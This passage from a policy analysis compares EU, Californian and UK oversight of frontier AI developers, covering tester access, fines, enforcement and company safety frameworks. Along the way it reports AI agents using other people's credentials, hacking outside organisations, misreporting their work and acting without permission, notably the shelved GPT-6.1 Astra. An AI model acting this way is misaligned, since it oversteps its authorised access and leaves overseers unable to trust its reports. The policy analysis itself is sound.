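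Anthropic said in its June statement that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The company was protesting against an order, so it had an obvious reason to praise a better process that doesn't exist yet. But its complaint was about unpredictability, which a well-written law would reduce.

### What a tester needs besides permission

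Like anybody else, AISI could use Fable 5.1, the public version of the withheld model, from the day it came out, but Fable's safeguards pass risky requests to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for the two models, notes that Fable's results on hacking tasks therefore look almost exactly like the older model's. A tester with only the public version would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8, and would learn very little about what a thief could do with the weights or what a user could do after getting past the safeguards.

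Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, another RUSI publication, distinguish three levels of access:

| Level | What the tester gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | The model's answers and basic documentation | Basic checks and a search for weaknesses |
| Grey box | Some of the model's internals, such as its raw reasoning; the ability to train it further; detailed documents on training and safeguards | Better attempts to draw out hidden abilities and find weaknesses |
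| White box | Weights, training data and full internal documents, including the developer's own findings | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

The imaginary company's agent logged in with a stranger's password. A black-box tester could see this behaviour if they happened to leave a password where the agent could find it. A grey-box tester could also read the model's reasoning and perhaps find out whether it had identified the password as someone else's. A white-box tester could look for the cause in the training material.

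Anthropic found a cause of this kind in Mythos 5.1. According to the commentary, some of the exercises that taught the model to use computers had rewarded it for guessing credentials, and the habit spread to other tasks. The company audited these exercises and found that about half either encouraged some form of hacking or made it possible. An outsider who saw only the model's answers could have spotted the habit but would have had to guess its cause.

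AISI's voluntary access has at times been deep. Ticong cites Anthropic's September 2025 account that government researchers received models at several stages of development, versions never released to the public, and internal security information, and that their findings led Anthropic to change its defences. The EU's code also provides for deep access by independent evaluators, but Hurel and colleagues object that it doesn't define the "appropriate access" it calls for, so a developer and an evaluator could disagree about almost anything beyond black-box access.

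California's law gives nobody access to models, but its disclosure rules let the public see whether outsiders tested one. Anthropic's report on the 5.1 models describes several outside tests, including one in which the firm Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours attacking Fable's safeguards.

Time matters as much as depth, because Britain could formally regain access and still be unable to do the most important testing. RUSI's commentary notes that the American executive order provides for thirty days of access before release, and asks whether a cyber review needs that long or whether this was simply the period that could be negotiated. If a developer has a model ready six weeks before launch and the US government has exclusive access for the full thirty days, AISI is left with twelve. That is enough for its light tests and perhaps its standard ones, but not for full expert testing.

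Developers also have a legitimate reason to limit access. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of outside testing, including theft of the model, compromised login details, and access that remains open after a test has ended. They recommend giving testers only the access each test requires, for a limited time. Their paper, which Google supported, draws on 39 experts, including some from the labs, and does not cover government regulators. But government testers face the same problem. When Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's test, AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. Testers learn the most from a model in that condition, but it can also do the most damage if something goes wrong. A law that gave a government the right to test models would need to specify how the government must contain them. Otherwise, a developer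 could cite the danger and hand over only the version that everyone else gets.

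## Whether developers have reason to fear enforcement

A developer that refuses to hand over a model, or skips a safety test it promised to run, breaks no law in Britain. In California it risks a penalty too small to matter much to a large company, and only if it made the promise in its published framework. In the EU it could be fined hundreds of millions of dollars or lose access to the European market. The Commission has not yet imposed either sanction, so how much a developer should fear them depends on how likely it thinks they are.

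### The maximum penalties for one company

Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $30 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is $900 million. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which is about 18 minutes of that developer's turnover. The UK's voluntary testing carries no penalty.

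The €15 million alternative matters for small developers. The Commission could fine a lab with €100 million in turnover as much as 15% of its turnover, whereas California couldn't seek a civil penalty from that lab.

California's total depends on the number of violations. The law firm Steptoe gives as examples a failure to publish or update the framework, to make the required disclosures, or to report a critical safety incident. Breaking the framework also counts. Consider again Company A, the imaginary developer that promised two weeks of testing by outside biologists and then released its model without it:

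| What counts as a violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The skipped test | 1 | $1 million |
| The skipped test, a false statement that it took place, and a late framework update | 3 | $3 million |
| The same three failures for each of five models | 15 | $15 million |
| Every day for a year that the untested model stays on sale | 365 | $365 million |

SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, but the last row relies on a strained reading. SB 942, a California law on labels for AI-generated media, makes each day of non-compliance a separate violation. SB 53 has no such provision, and a court could well conclude that the legislature left it out on purpose. The penalty also depends on the severity of the violation, so A might pay much less than $1 million for each.

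Developer A would need 900 violations of California's law for its fines to reach the EU's maximum. Even under the limit of $10 million per violation that the legislature removed from the California bill, A's three violations would have led to fines of at most $30 million, or 0.1% of its turnover.

A developer should expect to pay less than the EU's maximum fine. The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and any commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice. A careful company whose model did something nobody could reasonably have foreseen might owe nothing. Developers can also respond to the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

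But EU fines can be so much larger than Californian ones that even a small chance of an EU fine can outweigh a certain fine in California. A 1-in-300 chance of a $900 million fine costs a company $3 million on average, which equals the Californian maximum for all three of A's violations.

### The cost of refusing to answer

Published accounts disagree about the maximum fine for a developer that withholds information or access. Article 101 sets the same maximum, 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer, refusing access for an evaluation, and disobeying an order to fix or withdraw a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum for withholding either, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but may have been thinking of Article 99, which has a 1% tier for misleading national authorities.

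For the $30 billion developer, the difference is between a maximum fine of $300 million and one of $900 million. It matters most to a company that is hiding a violation. If the maximum fine for refusing access were a third of the maximum for the violation an evaluation would uncover, the company might do better to refuse. Under the actual text, the two maximums are the same.

According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can follow an unanswered request with another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Companies therefore seem to get a second chance to answer, but giving a false answer is probably riskier than giving a late one.

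### Why withdrawal may matter more than a fine

Suppose the $30 billion developer earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, and half of that depends on its best model. If the Commission orders the model off the EU market, the company loses about $8 million in revenue a day. In less than four months, the lost revenue exceeds the maximum fine.

A forced withdrawal could hurt a developer more than a fine. A company can set money aside for a fine and keep selling the model while it argues with the Commission. A withdrawal stops sales, and customers who move to a rival may not come back. The American export order in June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, showed how suddenly a government can force a model off the market.

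Withdrawing a model would also hurt the Europeans who use it. A hospital that relies on it to check software for security holes, for example, would lose access. The Commission would presumably hesitate to do that over an incomplete risk assessment, and developers know it. A threat to restrict one feature, such as the model's ability to act as an agent on the open internet, would be more believable.

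SB 53 gives California no power to withdraw a model, and Britain has none either.

Since July 2026, the European Commission has also been the only supervisor of AI systems whose developer made the underlying model (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). That should include products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission's new powers include inspections, fines and a daily penalty of up to 5%. If the percentage applies to average daily turnover, as it does in the Digital Services Act, a developer with $30 billion in annual turnover would pay up to $4.1 million for every day it failed to comply. Developers would also gain little by waiting for a case to expire, because under a draft regulation from October, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

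The Commission cannot fully enforce the rules against models released before August 2025 until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. If new models keep coming out at the recent pace, few of those older ones will still be at the frontier by then.

### Four months of EU enforcement

The AI Office had been holding technical dialogues with developers for about a year before it could punish any of them. When its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the European Commission said the dialogues would continue and, if anything, intensify. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July that officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' hacking incidents.

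The EU sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers. Mätzler found the office's approach "very cooperative" until then. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

That number makes the safety effort look larger than it was. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Questions about safety and security went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission wanted to know:

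- how they protect a model and its physical infrastructure, so that neither a person nor an AI can steal it
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor what people do with a model after its release

These are sensible questions, and the second and third address a weakness in the EU's rules, which leave developers to arrange most of the testing themselves. But the Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said it had left out some developers because it had been in close dialogue with them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had just hacked other organisations, were in contact with the Office, so they may have been left out of the first round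 of requests.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

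The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were more pointed than those in August, most of which a developer can answer by describing its policies. According to a report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. To answer these questions, a developer has to say what went wrong and what it did about it.

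On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, as Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays. As of 6 December 2026, then, the Commission had announced no formal proceeding against either company, and there was no public sign that it had fined any developer or used its power to evaluate a model. (Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers incidents that happen during a developer's own tests.)

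The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Cornelißen. This is useful to the EU, but ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, so letting it look for security holes does not by itself show the AI Office that a company manages its risks properly.

The EU moved from informal talks to formal requests within weeks, and about three months later it was reportedly preparing a case. This is fairly quick for a regulator, but enforcement has so far consisted mostly of letters.

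### A unit of 36 people

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. The UK's AISI, which has no rules to enforce, has more than a hundred technical specialists.

If the unit had to read every reply to the August requests, it would have about one person per company. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55, so their replies, the most technical, would take the most work to review. The office will also have to divide its staff between supervising models and its new responsibility for AI systems.

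The advocacy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The two figures may not cover the same jobs, since one is for a single unit and the other for the whole task. Pour Demain also campaigns for strict enforcement, which gives it a reason to recommend a high number. But Christoph also describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small and the office as badly under-resourced for its mandate.

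The Act's scientific panel, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, can warn the office about systemic risks, and the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build products on someone else's model. Through these channels, the office can learn with little effort about problems that 36 people would miss, since a developer's own employees and customers will often notice them first.

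Staff shortages limit the EU's power to check information more than its power to request it. Sending a request takes a few officials and a good list of questions, but checking the answer may take weeks of testing by people whom the developers would also like to hire. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and urge the EU to develop the ability to verify claims about computing power and test results. Until it does, developers have more reason to fear enforcement over an obvious gap in their paperwork than over a poor test described in a well-written report.

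### California's first year

A news search on 6 December 2026 found no case brought by California's attorney general under SB 53, more than eleven months after the law took effect, although critics have alleged breaches. The search is weaker evidence about investigations than about lawsuits, because a confidential inquiry would not appear in the news.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has at least planned for enforcement. In late 2025, he announced that his office would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). But they would help enforce all of the state's recent AI laws, including those on companion chatbots, deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated media. An office with a few specialists might reasonably start with a chatbot that has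 harmed a child, since that case would have a victim and a clear story to tell a jury, unlike a case about a sentence missing from a safety framework.

Steptoe notes that private parties cannot sue under SB 53, except for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation or unlawful restrictions on what they can report. If the attorney general is too busy to bring a case, a rival or customer who spots a broken promise can publicise it but cannot sue over it under this law.

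Cal OES, the disaster agency that receives the incident reports, has much experience with wildfires and earthquakes but little with AI. It has begun to gain some AI expertise, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, now works there. That report lists how to triage incident reports among the choices California faces at the start of implementation, which suggests the system is still being developed.

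California's best-known decision under its transparency law so far has been that the hack by OpenAI's agents fell below the reporting threshold. This is a problem for enforcement as well as reporting, because the state cannot penalise a developer for not reporting an event that the law does not require it to report, however alarming the event was.

The public will learn a little more from 2027, when Cal OES must produce its first annual summary of incidents and the attorney general must start publishing annual summaries of whistleblowers' reports. A low number in either would be hard to interpret. If Cal OES reports no critical safety incidents for 2026, that could mean nothing dangerous happened, developers failed to report what did, or the dangerous events hurt too few people to qualify.

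### Weak rules or quiet supervision

The lack of penalties could mean that the rules are too weak, or the authorities too timid, for a developer to get into trouble. It could also mean that supervision works before punishment becomes necessary. If an official tells a company that its security plan is inadequate, the company may fix it without the public ever finding out.

The second reading could be true of the EU. Its officials talk to developers regularly, and the Commission says these dialogues are meant to improve how developers assess and reduce risks. But the dialogues are confidential, and the Commission has not published a list of what they changed. The October requests are some evidence against this reading, since two companies that had been talking to the AI Office for months still gave it documents it considered insufficient. The requests also show that the office will take formal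 steps when talks fail, which gives developers a reason to take the talks seriously.

This reading has much less support in California, because SB 53 doesn't create a supervisor who discusses a company's plans with it. If developers there are complying, it is probably because the law mostly requires what the careful ones were already doing. The unflattering reading has more support. A developer that writes its own obligations can avoid breaking them without much supervision, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the legislature weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry and dropped provisions on safety and liability.

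The closest precedent for how the EU will enforce its AI rules is the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Its rules for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X that December, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. Christoph notes that none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. He argues that they still mattered because platforms that might have treated the law as a formality changed their approach when they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

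He gives no example, but the TikTok Lite case is one. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case about the app, which rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards in the EU because they might be addictive. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. That August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them permanently, and the Commission closed the case without a fine, so a count of penalties would miss it.

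X, by contrast, contested the case against it. The Commission fined it €120 million in December 2025, almost two years after opening proceedings, in the first fine under the Digital Services Act. If a case against OpenAI or Anthropic opened in January 2027 and took as long, the fine would arrive around the end of 2028. By then the models involved would be obsolete, and the company would have earned most of what it was going to earn from them.

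Some differences between the Digital Services Act and the AI Act favour developers. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum for models, and Christoph says that the former's enforcers had a larger staff and years of experience in competition cases. The AI Office also has to judge technology that changes during a case. The Commission must let a company see its file and answer the preliminary findings before any fine, under the procedural rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which took effect on 10 August 2026. American officials condemned the fine on X, so the Commission would have to expect a diplomatic row if it imposed a much larger one on an American AI company.

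The AI Office has so far kept pace with the Commission's enforcement against large platforms. The Commission took about four months to open its first case against one, and a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January would come four or five months after the AI Office gained its powers. TikTok's quick retreat suggests that such a case could change a developer's behavior well before any fine, particularly if the Commission threatened to restrict the product in the meantime. A developer willing to fight as X did could probably keep selling its model for a year or two.

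## Whether the rules change what developers do

A developer may change its conduct long before an authority punishes anyone, as its lawyers read a new law, rewrite the company's documents and tell the engineers what it requires. It is hard to distinguish these changes from those the company would have made anyway.

### One change, many possible causes

Suppose the imaginary company whose agent deleted a customer's backups hires an outside evaluator in December 2026. The EU's code requires outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and California requires the company to describe how it uses them. The UK's AISI may have suggested one after a test, and six of the company's rivals have just agreed with the White House to hire external auditors. The customer may be threatening to sue, and investors may be asking questions before a share sale. The company will probably announce whichever reason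 sounds best, so its announcement may not show whether the rules led to the hire.

Share sales put pressure on developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

CSIS found that the laws resemble what the industry was already doing. If a company published a safety framework before SB 53 and still publishes one, the law may have had no effect, or it may have kept the company from stopping. Outsiders could tell which only if the company tried to stop.

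A change that comes just before a legal deadline is better evidence that the rules caused it, especially if no scandal or product launch explains it. A difference between companies that signed the EU's code and companies that didn't would be only weak evidence, because the AI Act binds both groups and companies that were already careful are more likely to sign.

A company document that cites a law as the reason for a change is also useful evidence, although companies have motives for what they say about regulation. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then asked California for stricter rules in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported one expert's view that such rules might protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. The request came a month after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the company also had reason to repair its reputation.

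### New documents before the deadlines

The best evidence that the rules change what developers do is in the compliance documents they publish. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect, which is the timing one would expect if the law prompted it. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, less than three months before the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Kira Nolan writes in *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law* that this document matches the company's internal practices to the laws they have to satisfy, and names both California's act and the EU's code, so the document itself gives the law as a reason.

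According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks, either new or updated, as the American and European deadlines approached. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code, so a company could make this kind of change without signing. The institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, thinks the new frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear account of who makes decisions.

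Both Anthropic and OpenAI kept their compliance documents separate from their older voluntary policies, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This separation may weaken accountability. Suppose a company promises in its voluntary policy that outside biologists will spend two weeks testing each model, but writes in its compliance framework only that it uses "appropriate methods". It could skip the biologists without breaking the commitment that California can enforce, although it would still have to avoid misleading statements about what it had done. There is no evidence that either company separated its documents for this purpose, but SB 53 gives a cautious legal department some reason to do so.

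Some frameworks have become weaker. In the same 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute urges Anthropic to reverse changes it made in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, that companies had sometimes made their commitments less specific or weaker without clearly justifying the change. They point out that without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment. SB 53 requires developers to justify changes to the framework the law requires, but not to a separate voluntary policy.

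### What the scores can tell us

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a low score doesn't mean that a company violated the code or SB 53. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most of the companies could have done much better by copying their peers, since a company that matched the best of the others on every criterion would have scored 54%.

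A few of the study's criteria happen to match the EU code's recommendations on a separate risk executive and internal audit. The median score for a dedicated risk executive was zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The study appeared four months after the EU's duties began. If the code is changing how companies organise themselves, these scores should be among the first to rise.

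The public might not see some improvements, because the AI Office's unredacted copies of companies' frameworks can contain more than the public versions. The study also covers only what companies wrote down. A company could have an excellent risk executive whom its framework doesn't mention, or a good job description that nobody follows in practice.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more of what companies do, including their testing and whistleblowing policies. Its reviewers graded seven companies in July 2025, just before the EU's duties began, and again in December. On its scale a C is worth about 2 points:

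| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | +0.03 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | +0.21 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | +0.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | −0.06 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | +0.04 |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 0.62 | 1.12 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | +0.65 |

The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and the later ones from its *AI Safety Index Report* (2025). The scores don't show that signing the code helped. DeepSeek improved most without signing it, while Anthropic signed and barely changed. xAI signed the safety chapter and Meta refused, yet both got a D+ for their safety frameworks in December.

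The index scores don't rule out an effect from the code. DeepSeek started near the bottom, where publishing almost anything raises a score, while Anthropic had less room for easy improvements. Five months is also a short time, and the index covers topics that have little to do with the EU's rules. But the index provides no evidence that the code had already transformed its signatories by the end of 2025.

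Some evidence suggests that companies were becoming less open. The blog Controlplane Labs reports that only 30% of companies submitted their own reports for Stanford's 2025 transparency index, down from 74%. Mistral, a signatory, lost 37 points on the index, and Meta lost 29. These figures are second-hand, and much of the decline may have come before the EU's duties began. They also predate SB 53, so they can't show whether compulsory publication has since reversed the trend.

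### The first alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it in connection with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog, claimed that OpenAI violated California's new AI safety law by releasing a model without these safeguards. OpenAI disputes the claim, and Beatrice Nolan (2026) sets out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

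OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards are needed only if a model combines high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It had tested for that ability and concluded that the model lacked it. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts.

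The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation and has announced no decision. The state may have examined the complaint and found nothing, or it may never have examined it, so the lack of a public decision doesn't clear OpenAI.

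SB 53's good-faith exception covers false statements about compliance, but not a developer's failure to follow its own framework. If a court decided that OpenAI's framework did require the safeguards, the company's interpretation would probably help it more against a charge of lying about compliance than against a charge of failing to follow the framework.

The complaint shows that SB 53 can turn a dispute over a company's policy into a possible legal violation. OpenAI had to defend its reading of the policy in public and say it was confident it had complied. But there is no sign that it withdrew the model, added the disputed safeguards or tested again because of the complaint. Other developers could most easily avoid a similar dispute by writing "only if the model also has long-range autonomy" in their frameworks from the start, which would make the promise clearer but would not make the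 model safer.

Part of the problem is that no neutral party had checked. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outsiders assess whether a company follows its own framework, because this is often unclear. A reviewer could have quickly established which safeguards were in place for GPT-5.3-Codex. Interpreting the ambiguous sentence would have been harder, but the reviewer could at least have asked the company about it before the release.

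### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Safety laws matter most when they stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal why the company had scrapped the model's release. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's own researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing, according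 to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026).

Neither reason is a legal one, and no public evidence shows that a law caused the decision, though the law may have influenced it. OpenAI has signed the EU's code, and a model that takes unauthorised actions and then misreports them would be hard to defend in a Model Report. California's law would have required OpenAI to publish a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment alongside the release.

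But OpenAI writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so different managers could have followed the same rules and still released the model with a warning. The timing doesn't show that the rules changed OpenAI's decision either. European officials had been questioning OpenAI about its agents since July, a stock market listing was approaching, and OpenAI signed the White House accord the day after the announcement. All of these could have made the company more reluctant to risk another incident.

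The two leading companies' behaviour in August suggests that the rules left them considerable discretion over whether to pause work. Axios reported that OpenAI said it was pausing some work on its models over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. Both companies had signed the same code and were subject to SB 53, so the rules can't account for their different decisions. Their models and circumstances differed, so both decisions may have been right.

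The Hugging Face incident is a better explanation for what OpenAI did that summer. In a document about the first Astra model, OpenAI says it paused certain training for two weeks after the incident to strengthen system isolation, network controls and monitoring. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI adds that it now encrypts saved copies of such models during training, monitors everything they do, including their reasoning, and requires an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them. These changes to security and testing are substantial, and OpenAI attributes them to the danger of harmful cyber actions, whether by a misused model or by one acting on its own.

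Even here the EU may have had some influence. Since 2025, its code had called for protection against models that copy themselves out of storage, and the AI Office could impose fines from August 2026. But if the code had been enough, OpenAI would presumably have had more of these protections before its models hacked anyone.

Zeff calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. By then, the EU's duties had applied for more than a year. If they were regularly stopping releases, one might expect more such announcements, although a company can delay a model without disclosing the delay or the reason for it.

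### What METR found in Anthropic's private report

The second case is Anthropic's regular public risk reports. Much of what they contain is voluntary. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition, Mowshowitz praises the company for revealing alarming information that it "did not have to disclose".

One section covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models improve much faster has less time to find out whether each one is safe. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy therefore sets a threshold for acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it in two steps:

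1. It observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the work, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes both versions.

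The difference became public because Anthropic let METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

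The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not a plain lie. But a reader would have concluded that the threshold was still a safe distance away, when Anthropic thought it might already have passed the threshold. The measure is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter in practice. METR later estimated about 2 for October, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

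It is doubtful that any of the three regimes would have exposed this:

- **California** would have received a summary of the risks from internal use, but that could have repeated the public sentence. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the attorney general would have needed to know about the private version, probably from a whistleblower, and to show that a statement about the speed of research counts. If the acceleration threshold appears only in Anthropic's voluntary policy and not in its Californian framework, the state couldn't treat it as part of the legal promise.
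- **The EU** was best placed to find out. The Commission could have asked for the private version and compared the two, provided that officials knew to ask and that their powers covered evidence about unreleased models. The public might still have learned nothing, because the AI Office must protect confidential information.
- **The UK's AISI** might have learned about the acceleration from Anthropic in conversation. It couldn't have demanded the report, and would have risked its access by publishing what it knew.

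American securities law did make Anthropic say more. Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic told prospective investors, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. A company can owe investors a lot of money for a misleading filing. METR had published its findings five days before the amended filing, so METR as well as the lawyers may have influenced the wording.

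Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and kept control of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable if one worries about a race, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would be unnecessary if an existing regime already gave officials the full report.

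Voluntary review has still changed some conduct. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report. The review had originally concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's claims about automated research. Anthropic planned changes, and METR updated its review to reflect them. The terms of review have also improved. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered another part of the August report, although the company made no redactions. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether they affected the conclusions.

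Other companies besides Anthropic have let METR in. Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside the companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Meta had refused the EU's code, so its participation gives some support to the British theory that people are more open with a partner than with a regulator. But Meta may simply prefer an arrangement that it can end.

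### Which conduct responds to which regime

The regimes have visibly affected different parts of what companies do:

| Conduct | EU | California | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Probably fuller frameworks; OpenAI's names the code | Clearest effect, with Anthropic's framework published just before the law took effect | Little visible effect |
| Reporting | Companies have sent the AI Office documents, but their contents are confidential | Compulsory release reports; no public figures yet on incident reports | Companies choose what to tell AISI |
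| Security | Detailed requirements, but OpenAI links its known changes to cyber risks | No known change | Anthropic has credited government testers with improving its defences |
| Testing | Outside evaluators required, with exceptions; no public count of how often companies use them | Outside testing becomes visible, but remains optional | AISI tests models itself, often before release |
| Release decisions | No confirmed example | No confirmed example | No confirmed example |

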